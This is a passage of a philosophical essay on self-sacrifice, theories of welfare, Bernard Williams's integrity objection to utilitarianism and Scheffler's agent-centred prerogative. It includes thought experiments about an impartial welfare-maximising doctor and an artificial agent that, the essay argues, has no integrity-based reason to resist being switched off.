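| Overvold's restricted desires | Yes | No, because none of her desires counts |
| Heathwood's balance of satisfied desires | Yes | Usually not, unless her desires would have changed |
| Hedonism | Yes | Yes, if she loses more pleasure than pain |
| Objective theories | Yes | Yes, if she loses enough of the goods on the list |
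| Rosati's loss to the self | Yes | Yes, if dying damages whatever her self consists of |

Overvold's restriction lets the father's act count as self-sacrifice, but not the doctor's. Once we remove every desire that doesn't essentially involve her, she has none left, so no option is better or worse for her than any other. Strangely, this means that the most devoted person imaginable has the least to give up. Real doctors don't fit this description, though, because even the most selfless want to avoid pain, and the restriction doesn't exclude that desire.

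Suppose the doctor stays at home and lives for another thirty years, always wishing that the total were higher. Her only desire is frustrated throughout, whereas her death would have satisfied it, so on Heathwood's theory she would have lost nothing by dying. Heathwood discusses a similar case in which Alice spends Friday night at a soup kitchen instead of a disco. If, at the disco, she would have spent the whole evening wanting to be at the soup kitchen and formed no strong new desires, he thinks it is no longer clear that she gave anything up.

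The answer may change if the doctor's desire can be partly satisfied. Suppose she gains 0.9 units of welfare for each year she lives in a world nine-tenths as good as it could have been. She would then gain 27 units from thirty years at home and perhaps one unit from a final year in the better world, so dying would be a large sacrifice. But this assumes that a desire matters more the longer one holds it, and Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014) reports less agreement about that than about the importance of a desire's strength.

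She would also make a sacrifice if living longer would have changed what she wanted. Perhaps in retirement she would have come to love her garden and her grandchildren. She doesn't want those things now, but Heathwood's theory counts the desires she would have had. For the same reason, she might make a sacrifice by keeping her aim. If someone offered her a drug that would replace her concern for the world with a fondness for crosswords, she might refuse it because she is needed. Like the good Samaritan, she would then be turning down an easier life that would have satisfied more of her desires.

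According to hedonism and objective theories of welfare, losing something can make a person worse off even if she doesn't want it. Someone who enjoys music but doesn't care whether she hears any more of it still loses that pleasure when she dies. An agent's indifference to its own future is therefore poor evidence that it has nothing to lose.

### Agents without welfare

An agent with no welfare can't sacrifice itself on any account of self-sacrifice that requires a loss of welfare. Heathwood says that an act is a self-sacrifice only if some alternative would have given the agent more welfare, and no alternative would give this agent any. Switching the agent off or giving its job to another agent may still displace it. Either of these, or changing its aims, may be bad for the world, but none of the three is bad *for* the agent.

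Whether a particular machine has welfare also depends on the theory. For a hedonist, it depends on whether the machine feels pleasure or pain. On Heathwood's simple theory, a machine that really has desires has welfare even if it feels nothing, though we would have to show that its aims are desires in the relevant sense. An objective theorist has to decide whether knowledge and achievement benefit something that has no experiences.

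The difference can change what an impartial maximiser does. Suppose that going would kill the doctor, so that the 127 units under a good successor all belong to other people. Her threshold for going is still about 90% confidence. A machine with no welfare in the same job would produce only 100 units by staying, because the doctor's total includes 10 units of her own welfare. Its threshold is therefore 150/177, or just under 85%. At 85% confidence, the machine should go but the doctor should stay.

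The machine applies the same rule and has less to lose, so it would give way more readily without being any more generous. It may also be unsure whether it has welfare. At 85% confidence, going is worth only about 100.5 units, so a 5% chance that the machine has as much welfare at stake as the doctor would roughly balance the two options.

### Giving up more than others gain

A maximiser has to refuse to lose 10 units of welfare to give a friend 9, but most people would permit this sacrifice. Lange's *Other-Sacrificing Options* credits the philosopher Michael Stocker with first pointing out, in *Agent and other* (1976), that ordinary morality allows people to discount their own interests in this way. In Lange's example, if you can give a friend 1 unit or yourself 5, you may choose either. But if you can give one friend 1 unit or another, equally dear to you, 5, many people think you must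 help the one who would gain 5. On this view, you may give up the larger benefit only when it is your own.

Lange quotes Douglas Portmore as saying that you may not sacrifice one person's greater good for another's smaller one, even if the first person permits it. This seems too strong. If a friend asks you to give her theatre ticket to her son, who will enjoy the play less, you hardly wrong her by doing so. Consent looks like a natural explanation of the asymmetry, since people who sacrifice themselves have agreed to it, but Lange notes that Stocker and Michael Slote both argued against this explanation.

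Lange also thinks the asymmetry has exceptions. In one example, Ann has a colleague, Beth, who has been mean to her for no reason and won't stop. Ann can help either Beth or a newcomer, and Beth would benefit slightly more. Lange argues that Beth's treatment of Ann makes it permissible for Ann to help the newcomer. If so, it isn't always wrong to help one person when someone else would benefit more.

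In 1984, Slote made a point similar to Stocker's, using cases that affect nobody else. Someone who passes up a pleasure or fails to avoid a pain may be stupid or irrational, but according to common sense this isn't morally wrong. *Asymmetry and Self-Sacrifice* (Sider 1993) illustrates the claim with a pair of cases. In the first, Gallant would get 5 units of pleasure from a film, but he doesn't feel like going and stays at home. In the second, Gallant would love to go, but Goofus has the only ticket, which only Gallant can use, and tears it up out of spite. Gallant loses 5 units in both cases, but only Goofus seems to have done anything wrong.

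A preference utilitarian might explain this by pointing out that Gallant wanted to go in only one of the cases. Sider therefore changes the first case so that Gallant really wants to see the film but stays at home anyway. His choice is odd and perhaps foolish, but it still doesn't seem immoral. On Overvold's broad use of "want", the case is impossible, because whatever Gallant did is what he most wanted to do. Heathwood's theory can allow it, since Gallant might have wanted the film much more once it had started.

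A utilitarian can also accept that Gallant's choice wasn't the best one without calling it wrong. The introduction to Miller and Williams's collection describes David Lyons's reading of John Stuart Mill, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a rule worth enforcing through punishment, disapproval or guilt, not just because it fails to maximise happiness. There is a good case for enforcing a rule against tearing up other people's tickets, but a much weaker one for making people feel guilty about being too generous, since they already bear the loss themselves and the guilt might put them off more useful generosity. Scalar utilitarians, who only rank acts as better or worse, would say that Gallant chose the worse option.

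This is a reasonable defence of utilitarianism, but it doesn't change what an impartial maximiser would do. In Gallant's place, the maximiser would go to the film, whether or not anyone would blame it for staying at home.

Sider prefers to change the theory. He first considers selfless utilitarianism, which tells agents to maximise everyone's welfare except their own. This would oblige him to undergo extreme pain, costing him 20 units, to spare someone else an inconvenience worth 1. He thinks he may do that if he likes, but that he certainly doesn't have to. His proposal, which he calls Self/Other Utilitarianism, uses two totals. Let $V(a)$ be the total welfare that act $a$ would produce, and $V_{-A}(a)$ the total leaving out the agent. An act $a$ is wrong only if there is an alternative $b$ with

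$$V(b) > V(a) \quad \text{and} \quad V_{-A}(b) > V_{-A}(a).$$

Gallant may stay at home because going would raise the first total but not the second. Goofus must not tear up the ticket, because handing it over would raise both. Sider may either accept the 20 units of pain or let the other person be inconvenienced, because each choice makes one of the totals higher.

Sider's rule gives people more freedom to sacrifice themselves, but very little freedom to refuse. Suppose a woman has the last place in a lifeboat and could give it to a stranger. If she has 40 units of welfare ahead of her and he has 30, a maximiser must keep the place, whereas Sider's rule lets her choose. If she has 30 and he has 40, giving up the place raises both total welfare and the total for everyone but her, so Sider's rule requires her to drown. The same holds whenever a sacrifice raises total welfare, because the others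 must then gain more than the agent loses. Most people would call the woman heroic for giving up her place in either case, and wouldn't think she had to.

Sider's rule still requires Godwin's valet to choose to die. On the earlier numbers, saving the archbishop yields 530 units of welfare against 50, or 530 against 20 if we leave out the valet's own welfare. A theory that permitted him to save himself would have to let him give his own welfare more weight than an equal amount of someone else's.

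## Williams's integrity objection and the replies

Giving extra weight to the valet's own welfare would help him because his welfare is what he stands to lose, but Bernard Williams thought the utilitarian calculation could go wrong even when the agent would gain by following it. In *A critique of utilitarianism*, Williams (1973) described two men who could each make things go better by doing something they abhor, and argued that utilitarians can't make sense of their reluctance. The essay makes up the case against utilitarianism in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, and J. J. C. Smart wrote the defence. According to a later chapter on the essay, also called *Critique of utilitarianism*, Williams came to regret its "excess of polemical assertiveness" but never gave up its claims.

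### George and Jim

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. Poor health limits the work he can do. His wife has to work to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he can't accept, because he opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on whether or not George joins it. If George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will probably push the research along faster. The older chemist made the offer partly because that man's zeal alarms him. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

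Jim is on a botanical expedition and ends up by accident in the square of a small South American town, where soldiers have tied twenty people up against a wall. Their captain explains that his men are about to kill these people, a random group of the inhabitants, as a warning to others after recent protests against the government. Since Jim is an honoured visitor, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one of them. If he does, the other nineteen can go free to mark the occasion. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. Jim considers seizing a gun, but the soldiers would clearly then kill everyone, including him. The captives and the other villagers understand the offer and are begging him to accept.

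For a utilitarian, George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought utilitarians would find both answers obvious, and he took this as a bad sign. He judged the utilitarian answer wrong in George's case but supposed it was probably right in Jim's. So he wasn't defending an absolute ban on killing, and he thought it might even be a mark of good sense to believe that no such ban could survive every imaginable disaster. He objected that Jim can't find the answer just by asking a utilitarian's questions, because they leave out whether Jim or Pedro does the killing.

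### Who does the killing

Negative responsibility is the idea that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Williams thought consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, must accept it. They place ultimate value on states of affairs, so they judge an act by comparing what the world will contain if the agent does it with what it will contain if he doesn't. When a bad result comes about through someone else's decision, they treat that decision as just another cause.

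Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, illustrates this by changing Jim's options. Suppose there were no Pedro, and Jim had to shoot either one person or all twenty. Apart from who feels guilty afterwards, the effects on welfare would be the same as in the original case. A utilitarian must therefore regard refusing the captain's offer as just as bad as personally killing twenty people.

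Williams saw negative responsibility as an extreme form of impartiality. Many people accept that "it's me" is no reason to give someone a larger share of the benefits. Utilitarians go further and hold that it also makes no difference who *produces* a benefit or a harm. Someone who stops short of this might think that the world is better when more people keep their promises, but that she should keep hers even if doing so leads several other people to break theirs.

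Williams based his case on the distinction between one's own projects and other people's, not on the one between acting and letting things happen, which he considered important but too unclear to rely on heavily in hard cases. He did not think Jim could say that the captives were none of his business. But although Jim's refusal would leave Pedro an opportunity to shoot, it wouldn't make him shoot, and if the captain said that Jim had left him no alternative, the captain would be lying.

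A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* challenges this distinction by asking whether our duty to send money to famine victims depends on whether drought or corrupt government caused the famine. If it mattered greatly whose project, if anyone's, lay behind a disaster, we might owe less to the victims of corrupt officials than to the victims of drought, which is hard to believe. Williams could reply that he only wanted us to take the distinction seriously, and that he himself asked why it seems to have less force for Jim than for George. But he didn't answer that question, so his readers have no general account of when the distinction matters.

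The handout also suggests how a consequentialist might keep negative responsibility and still explain why Jim seems so different from Pedro. Perhaps Jim's refusal would be as wrong as Pedro's shooting, but Jim would deserve less blame because his motives would be less bad. This is plausible as a verdict on Jim afterwards, but it doesn't help him decide. It is also awkward for Smart, who thought we should praise and blame people according to how much good doing so produces.

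### Counting the agent's distress

A utilitarian might object that the calculation has left out Jim's and George's feelings. Jim could have nightmares for the rest of his life, and George could be miserable at the laboratory. Williams replied that one man's nightmares can't weigh much against nineteen lives. And if Jim feels terrible because he believes he did wrong, a utilitarian has to regard the feeling as a mistake, since by utilitarian standards he did the right thing.

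If utilitarians count such feelings even when they are mistaken, they must also count distress caused by prejudice. Williams imagined a small racial minority that does no particular harm, living among citizens so prejudiced that merely knowing about the minority distresses them. With enough of that distress, removing the minority could increase total welfare. A utilitarian can avoid this conclusion by refusing to count distress that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards, but that would also exclude Jim's and George's distress.

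Counting Jim's distress also misunderstands it. Suppose a woman stays off a bridge because she thinks it will collapse. A tranquilliser would relieve her anxiety but wouldn't affect her reason for staying off, which concerns the bridge. Jim's horror likewise expresses the thought that it would be wrong to shoot a helpless captive. Utilitarians who call him squeamish invite him to treat the horror as an unpleasant experience, like nausea, but doing so can't help him judge whether the thought is true. Williams wrote that to regard one's moral feelings as "happenings outside one's moral self" is to lose one's integrity.

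The woman may be wrong about the bridge, as Jim may be about the shooting. Williams gave good reasons to think that Jim can't settle the matter by weighing his feelings, but those reasons don't show that his feelings are a good guide.

### Stepping aside

Williams called the projects in which a person is most deeply involved *commitments*. People can be committed to a person, a cause, a career or even the pursuit of danger. Venkatesh contrasts someone who enjoys the tune of an aria with an opera-lover, who studies the form, follows new productions and argues for opera's value. Opera has become part of the opera-lover's identity. Integrity, in Williams's sense, is the connection between an agent's actions and their commitments.

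With the steps written out, his argument is roughly this:

1. A utilitarian agent should do whatever will produce the most welfare, using whatever means are within reach.
2. Which act will do so depends on other people's projects, because the agent should help the harmless ones along and frustrate the harmful ones.
3. So there is no limit to how far other people's projects can determine what the agent should do.
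4. The agent's own commitments enter the calculation only as possible sources of satisfaction, alongside everyone else's.
5. But a committed agent's actions flow from commitments that he takes seriously as what his life is about.
6. He can't take a commitment seriously in this way and also regard it as one satisfaction among others, which he should drop whenever other people's projects change the sum.
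7. So it is absurd to demand that he regard it like that, and the demand alienates him from his actions and from their source in his convictions.

Once the utilities have been added up, Williams thought it absurd to demand that the agent "should just step aside from his own project and decision" and accept the result. He argued that this would turn the agent into a channel that takes in everyone's projects and puts out the best decision, and would be an attack on his integrity "in the most literal sense".

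Williams did not object to the utilitarian treatment of ordinary wants. If you are looking forward to a quiet evening and a neighbour needs a lift to hospital, you can reasonably accept that your evening mattered but the neighbour's need mattered more. He denied that people can treat their deepest commitments in this way. He also thought that utilitarians couldn't just wish such commitments away, because the general aim of maximising welfare depends on people having other aims.

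Venkatesh points out that somebody could adopt utilitarianism itself as a project. Their actions would then come from their own project whenever they did what the calculation required. Williams's argument therefore applies to people who also have other commitments, which is nearly everyone.

The objection also requires that George be committed to not working on chemical weapons himself. Suppose he instead wanted as little research into them as possible, like the scientist who wants malaria gone and doesn't mind who eradicates it. His own commitment would then give him a reason to take the job, because the other chemist would do more of the research, and he wouldn't have to step aside from that commitment. Williams raised a similar question about Jim when he asked how far a strong objection to killing people is just a strong objection to their being killed, but he left it open.

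### What the objection is about

Williams argues that utilitarians misdescribe how George's opposition to chemical weapons is related to what he does. This differs from the complaint that they ask too much of him. A higher salary might answer that complaint, but the job already pays decently and his family badly needs the money. In the utilitarian description, George is in a position to affect various people's satisfactions, and his opposition matters because he would find it satisfying to act on it. But George doesn't oppose chemical weapons for the satisfaction of opposing them. He decides on the basis of his opposition, and once he treats it as one more item to weigh, he no longer holds it in the way he did.

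Readers have disagreed about how to turn this into an argument. R. M. Hare, a prominent utilitarian who had taught Williams at Oxford, treated George and Jim as counterexamples, cases where utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. This doesn't fit Jim's case, and Williams rejected it. If the stories have a resonance, he wrote in 1995, "it is not the sound of a principle being dented by an intuition". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the remark, also warns against treating integrity as a virtue like honesty that utilitarians could simply add to the things they count.

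According to Venkatesh, Elizabeth Ashford (2000) took the objection to be that utilitarians ask people to set aside commitments that make them who they are. She replied that any plausible moral theory requires this in an emergency, and that emergencies are common in a world with so much extreme poverty alongside so much wealth. This is a strong answer to the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. But that complaint would have to be about how much George gives up, and in Williams's example he would be better off in most ways if he took the job.

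The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more radical reading, centred on alienation. On this reading, agency always belongs to a particular person, and deciding what to do is always deciding what *I* will do, so the wholly impartial agent that utilitarians imagine makes no sense. The premise that every decision is somebody's seems too weak to support that conclusion. A triage nurse decides, in the first person, to treat the worst injuries first, and she is no less an agent for ignoring which patients she likes. Williams could accept this, since he allowed that impartiality is one ethical consideration among others. The nurse also has to be impartial only during her shift, whereas strict utilitarianism requires impartiality all the time.

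Venkatesh thinks Williams had a narrower point about psychology. A person committed to a project can't regard it impartially or as dispensable, but a utilitarian has to regard every project in both ways, so a utilitarian can't have commitments. Regarding a project as dispensable here means being willing to consider dropping it in the normal course of deciding what to do. Commitments usually limit which options people consider. Jim and George may act against theirs, but only after an unfamiliar and disturbing kind of thinking, whereas for a utilitarian, Jim's choice is one more comparison of harms and benefits.

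On this reading, utilitarians might still be right about morality even if Williams is right about the psychology. Venkatesh recommends that they accept the conclusion and give up commitments in Williams's sense. He argues that our projects depend on those of others, so refusing ever to regard our own as dispensable for other people's sake is less attractive than Williams made it seem. This position is consistent, but it confirms that total utilitarians are asking people to change considerably.

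Marshall (2025) argues in *The Meaning of Integrity* that the issue is the authority of a person's commitments. He takes these to be ethical judgements, and so quite different from strong desires. A vegetarian who cares about animals and finds only pork schnitzel on the menu doesn't weigh her principles against the meal. If she decides that she has been vegetarian all day and may as well eat it, she was never committed. On Marshall's reading, commitments don't have to determine what the agent does, but they always supply reasons, and no moral system can require her to ignore them. He compares Jim with Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet can sail to Troy. His obligation to her is as strong after the decision as before, so he will be racked with regret whether or not he chose correctly.

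Marshall's best evidence comes from a later essay by Williams, in which a man can rescue only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. If he thinks both that she is his wife and that it is permissible in such situations to save one's wife, Williams says, he has "one thought too many". The man wants to save her and the moral theory may well permit it, so the theory places no burden on him. On Marshall's view, it still attacks his integrity if it requires him to act on a general permission, because the fact that she is his wife is already a sufficient reason.

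This is a good argument against treating the objection as a complaint about burdens. It also makes the objection easier for a utilitarian to accommodate, because it may be that Jim should shoot but shouldn't find it easy. A utilitarian can agree that a decent man would regret the captive's death for ever, but can't accept that Jim's commitment gives him a reason whose force doesn't depend on anybody's welfare. Marshall describes how such reasons figure in the thinking of committed people, but a utilitarian will want to know why those people are right.

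### Juan and Linda

Perhaps utilitarians can let people have commitments without asking them to always see those commitments as dispensable. The American philosopher Peter Railton defended this possibility in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He described a *sophisticated consequentialist*, who is committed to leading the life that does the most good but doesn't assume that constant calculation is the way to lead it.

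Juan is devoted to his wife Linda, and if a friend asks why he does so much for her, he says he loves her. The friend knows Juan has principles and asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a marriage like his, and that nobody could if everyone kept asking who was most in need. He adds that people who try to save the world without anyone close to them tend to burn out. He doesn't think about any of this when he does things for Linda, but if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible, he would try to change it.

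Railton then made the case harder. Juan and Linda live apart for work and usually see each other every other week. One week she sounds low, so he makes an extra trip. He could have given the fare to Oxfam towards a well in a drought-stricken village, and the donation might have done more good even after counting Linda's low spirits and any damage to the marriage.

Railton's consequentialist can say that the trip was wrong but that Juan should remain the sort of man who makes it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the well would have produced 30 more units of welfare than the trip, and that Juan's way of life produces 1,000 units over the years. If he were disposed to compare Linda with a well every time he thought of buying a ticket, his marriage would suffer, he would become discouraged, and the total would be 900. Keeping his present disposition is therefore better, even though it produced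 30 fewer units that week. Parfit would call the trip "blameless wrongdoing".

Juan's remark about what would happen if everyone kept asking who was in most need is weaker than it sounds. Venkatesh shows why with a case from the philosopher Fred Feldman. Several adults are spread around the edge of a frozen pond when a child falls through the ice in the middle. If two or more go out, they will all fall in. But if you know nobody else is going, you should go, even though it would be a disaster if everyone did. Similarly, the world might be much worse if everyone gave up their close relationships and slightly better if only Juan did. His remark about burning out is the better argument, because it concerns what would happen to him.

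Williams thought that indirect defences of this kind were unstable. He replied that if Smart tells people to follow rules because calculating takes too long, that reason no longer applies once somebody has noticed that breaking the rule would do more good. He compared such rules to a company's procedure for handling bills, which saves money only as long as nobody interrupts it to check a particular bill. This objection works well against rules that exist to save time, but less well against love, which Juan can't suspend for a weekend because he has noticed that the money would do more good if spent on wells.

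In a later essay, Williams made the deeper criticism that someone who justifies his love by its good effects has to look at it from outside, as a device for producing them. Williams wrote that there is "no conceivable exercise" that consists in stepping completely outside oneself and evaluating all one's commitments together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a reply to indirect utilitarians in general. Juan, however, does not need to evaluate all his commitments at once. People sometimes ask whether their work is ruining their marriage, or whether a cause they have served for years is doing any good, and they rely on their other commitments to answer. Asking does not seem to make them less committed.

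Juan is a recognisable and rather likeable husband, so if the psychological argument implies that he isn't really committed to Linda, it probably sets too high a standard for commitment. But he has an advantage over George and Jim because he rarely has to weigh the consequences. George and Jim already know exactly what will happen if they refuse, so a policy of not calculating can't help them.

Venkatesh gives George a different reason against taking the chemical weapons job. Railton remarked that commitments may be closely tied to the self, and that a sensible hedonist won't readily act against that self. Venkatesh adds that George's opposition to chemical weapons will affect for decades how he votes, what he says and which marches he joins. Taking the job would probably weaken that opposition, since he would then depend on the weapons for his living. If all those future acts would do 100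 units of good, the job has to do more than 100 to be worth taking.

This may well change the answer in a realistic version of the case, but it doesn't meet Williams's objection. George would be turning the job down because his opposition has a high expected value, and if the other chemist were zealous enough, George would have to accept it. Williams thought that for someone willing to see his own commitments in this way, "the argument in any serious case is over anyway".

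Railton shows how a human being could accept a utilitarian standard and stay married. But Juan, the husband in his example, is not a strict impartial maximiser, because a strict maximiser with the same information would have stayed at home and given the travel money to charity.

### Commitments that deserve no protection

Pedro may have commitments too. Suppose he has built his life around serving the regime and regards terrorising villagers as his calling. If he lowered his rifle because the utility calculation required it, he would be stepping aside from his own project and decision. Yet few people would find it absurd to demand that he do so. If integrity excuses George, it seems it should also excuse sincere torturers and fanatics.

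This reply assumes that Williams meant integrity to work as an excuse. But he thought that Jim should probably act against his commitment, so he can't have thought that having a commitment is enough to make it right to act on it. Venkatesh likewise thinks the objection would be implausible if it ruled out every morality that doesn't depend on what projects an agent happens to have. Williams could also say that Pedro should lower his rifle because the captives have done nothing to deserve death. That is a better reason than a sum of satisfactions, and a demand based on it doesn't treat Pedro as a channel for other people's satisfactions. Utilitarians, by contrast, have to count Pedro's satisfaction in his work as a tiny point in favour of the shooting, which is a problem for their view.

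Even so, the argument from alienation does not distinguish George's commitment from Pedro's. Both men care deeply about their projects, and acting against them would alienate either man from his convictions. We need some other standard to explain why this alienation matters in George's case but not in Pedro's. If that standard is how the commitment affects other people, utilitarians will feel vindicated.

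Williams's own views about reasons sharpen the difficulty. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if it is suitably connected with what that person already cares about. Marshall cites Williams's example of a man who treats his wife brutally and cares about nothing that would give him a reason to treat her better. Williams thought we can call such a man selfish, cruel and much else, but can't truthfully say that he has a reason to stop. Someone who accepts this can still condemn Pedro and try to disarm him, but can't claim that Pedro is ignoring reasons of his own.

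### Scheffler's prerogative

Samuel Scheffler, an American philosopher, tried to answer Williams by changing what utilitarians ask of people. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), he proposed a hybrid theory that keeps most of consequentialism but adds an *agent-centred prerogative*, which permits people to give their own interests and projects extra weight, up to a limit. His reason, which Marshall quotes, is that people care about their projects partly because the projects are theirs, and still do after the impersonal calculation has taken everything into account. Scheffler thought a moral theory should reflect this by sometimes leaving people free to do less than the best.

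A simple way to set the limit is with a multiplier. If $L$ is what the agent would lose by making a sacrifice, $G$ is what others would gain by it, and $M$ is the multiplier, the agent may refuse as long as

$$G \le M \times L.$$

With a multiplier of 5, an agent may refuse a loss of 10 unless others would gain more than 50. An impartial maximiser has a multiplier of 1, so it must accept the loss whenever others would gain more than 10.

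The woman in the lifeboat, who has 30 units of welfare ahead of her, may now keep her place, because the stranger would gain only 40 and the limit is 150. The doctor may keep her post if leaving it would kill her. She would lose 10 units, and the better administrator would bring other people 27 more than she does, which is below the limit of 50. Both women may also choose to make the sacrifice. This option distinguishes a prerogative from a bias, since a doctor who counted her own welfare five times over would have to stay.

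Godwin's valet would lose 30 units by dying, while others would gain 510, after subtracting the 20 he would have brought them by living. With a multiplier of 5, he may refuse only if others would gain no more than 150, so he still has to die for the archbishop's book. He could refuse only if the multiplier were at least 17.

The prerogative almost reverses Sider's rule. It lets people refuse a sacrifice when others would gain more than they would lose, but it doesn't let anyone lose 10 units of welfare so that a friend can gain 9, because nobody may count their own welfare for less than other people's. A theory that matched common opinion would need to permit both.

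The multiplier also seems to permit too much. Suppose a man could gain 10 units by stealing a stranger's medicine, and the stranger would lose 40. If he leaves the medicine alone, he forgoes 10 and the stranger is better off by 40, which is within the limit of 50. So the formula allows the theft just as it allows him to refuse to help. A defender could say that the prerogative covers refusing to help but not causing harm. That would bring back the distinction between acting and letting things happen, which Williams thought too unclear to rely on much in hard cases.

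Applied to Jim, the prerogative wrongly makes his permission to refuse depend on how badly he would suffer after the shooting. Suppose each captive has 30 units of welfare ahead, so that the nineteen would gain 570 between them if Jim shot one. If Jim would lose 100 units to guilt and nightmares, the limit is 500 and he has to shoot. If he would lose 120, the limit is 600 and he may refuse. Williams, however, had argued that Jim's horror isn't a loss to be weighed in this way.

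If the multiplier applies only to welfare, it doesn't help George. His salary, his children's improvement and his wife's relief may easily leave him better off at the laboratory, even after counting his bad conscience, and then he has no loss to multiply. Scheffler's idea was broad enough to cover projects as well as welfare, so he could let George give extra weight to his opposition to the weapons. But the theory would still limit that weight from outside, and Marshall thinks this is just what Williams objected to. George would be asking permission to act on his own convictions, as the husband did before rescuing his wife.

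Scheffler answered that nearly every moral view implies that people should give up their projects if things get bad enough, and a theory that never did would be complete egoism. So if Williams objected to any such limit, his objection would count against almost every morality. Marshall accepts much of this, since he thinks the target is any system that tells people to deliberate impartially, including Kant's. But Williams also supposed that Jim should probably shoot, and presumably he would have been less sure if there had been two captives instead of twenty, so he seems to need a limit somewhere too. Scheffler's proposal at least makes the limit explicit, though nothing in the theory fixes the multiplier at 5 instead of 3 or 17.

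The prerogative would make very little difference to an impartial maximiser. It permits an agent to refuse a sacrifice, but an agent that cares only about total welfare would not want to refuse. A maximiser that accepted Scheffler's theory would make way just as often, though it would no longer think it had to.

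## Agents with no project but the general good

Williams's objection may not apply to the impartial maximiser, for the same reason that Scheffler's prerogative does not. An agent that cares only about total welfare has no other commitment that a welfare calculation could override, so it is hard to see what following the calculation could alienate it from.

In "Persons, Character and Morality" (1976), later included in *Moral Luck*, Williams explained why some commitments matter so much. The essay concerns what gives people any interest in having a future.

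### What a person lives for

A man who is wondering whether to go on living may want a coffee and want to get the dishes washed, but these desires don't help him decide, because he has them only on the assumption that he will be alive. If he also wants to see his daughter grow up, or to finish a book, that gives him a reason to go on living. Williams called a desire that gives such a reason a *categorical desire*.

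A *ground project* is a commitment that gives a person such a reason to go on living. Scripter (2024), in *Ground Projects and the Joy of Living*, notes that Williams used "project" broadly enough to include loving someone. Most people have a network of these projects, and Williams thought they would have to lose all or most of it before life lost its meaning. When people never wonder whether to go on living, it is because they have ground projects.

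Williams used these ideas to limit what morality can demand. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person's ground projects give him his reason for wanting a future.
2. Impartial morality can require him to give them up whenever others would gain enough.
3. If he did, he would no longer have any interest in being in the world.
4. It can be unreasonable to give up, for the sake of the impartial good, the very thing that gives one an interest in being in the world at all.

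The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought Williams had this backwards. In his view, people look for worthwhile projects because they intend to go on living and don't want to be bored. If a man fights off an attacker, we can see that he had a reason without knowing anything about his projects. Scripter replies that Williams had already granted the strength of the bare drive to stay alive. But a man who seriously asks whether to go on living can't settle the question just by noticing that he wants to. He needs to want something else, even if it is only to develop new desires.

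That last possibility weakens the third step. People who lose what they lived for sometimes find something new, so they may be wrong when they predict that they will have nothing left to live for. Scripter draws on the Japanese philosopher Masahiro Morioka, who describes a joy that can come when the framework of someone's life collapses and another replaces it. Nobody can count on this happening, so it hardly makes it reasonable to demand the loss.

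### Three agents

Suppose the doctor who runs the vaccination programme has a brother whose ground projects are making violins and bringing up his daughter alone. He could do more good by sending the girl to relatives, closing the workshop and spending the rest of his life at a remote clinic. Williams's claim fits him well, because he would survive, perhaps in reasonable comfort, but without the things he wanted to survive for. If he died to save his daughter, he would lose all his future welfare but still be serving one of his ground projects. Williams objects to requiring the brother to give up what he lives for, which isn't always the same as giving up his life.

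The doctor wants only for total welfare to be as high as possible. Venkatesh notes in *Against commitment* (2022) that Williams's own examples of projects include this one. According to *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, Williams also allowed that ground projects may be altruistic or require self-sacrifice. If a better administrator could take over only after the doctor's death, the doctor would frustrate her own ground project by staying alive.

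This is an odd ground project, though. The doctor's brother wants to see his daughter grow up, which gives him a reason to stay alive until she has. The doctor's wish for high total welfare gives her almost no reason to stay alive once an equally good replacement arrives, even though the wish is as strong as ever, and this is why she can give herself up so calmly.

She would lose the project itself if maximising total welfare required her to take the drug that left her caring only about crosswords. She would be acting on her deepest commitment when she took it, but afterwards she might find that crosswords weren't enough to live for.

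Suppose the doctor is replaced by an artificial agent that engineers have built to maximise welfare and do nothing else. It never had any other attachments to give up. If it is committed to its aim, it keeps its integrity when it lets someone switch it off for the greater good. If it only carries out instructions and isn't committed to anything, it has no integrity to lose. In either case, Williams's objection gives it no reason to resist being switched off.

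The fact that engineers gave the machine its aim doesn't show that the aim isn't its own, since the violin maker didn't choose the upbringing that made him love violins either. A more important difference is that he can examine one commitment in the light of another, for instance by asking whether the workshop is taking too much of his time with his daughter, while a machine with a single aim has no other commitments to consult. It can check whether holding the aim raises total welfare, but it has no basis for judging whether total welfare is the right thing to raise.

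### What Williams could answer

Williams could say that the doctor keeps her integrity only because she has already become what he complained of, a channel for other people's projects. What she does each day depends entirely on what other people want and how they behave. But a paramedic's work depends on other people's accidents, and we don't usually think this alienates her from it.

Williams would also find it hard to call the doctor unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Miranda Fricker's reading of him as a defender of "ethical freedom", who holds that reason leaves much open about how to live and that people may shape their projects to suit their characters. It would be strange to grant this freedom to an opera-lover and deny it to the doctor. And since Williams thought that people's reasons depend on what they already care about, he couldn't insist that she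 has a reason to take up a hobby.

His best answer is an earlier argument, from *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, that promoting welfare can't be the only aim. Utilitarians have the general project of bringing about the best outcomes, but a good outcome can't consist only of people carrying out that project. People must also have what Williams called first-order projects, such as getting enough to eat, bringing up children, playing music or campaigning against a war, and a good outcome consists partly in these projects succeeding together. Without them, he wrote, the general project "would have nothing to work on, and would be vacuous".

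Two friends choosing a restaurant have the same problem if each wants only to eat wherever the other would like to eat. They have no basis for choosing until one of them admits to wanting a particular kind of food.

Williams had in mind projects that the utilitarian shares with other people, but his argument requires only that *somebody* has projects besides the general good, so it causes trouble only if nobody does. The doctor works among parents who want their children to live, so she has plenty to do even if she wants nothing for herself. The same is true of a machine that serves human beings.

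### A society of maximisers

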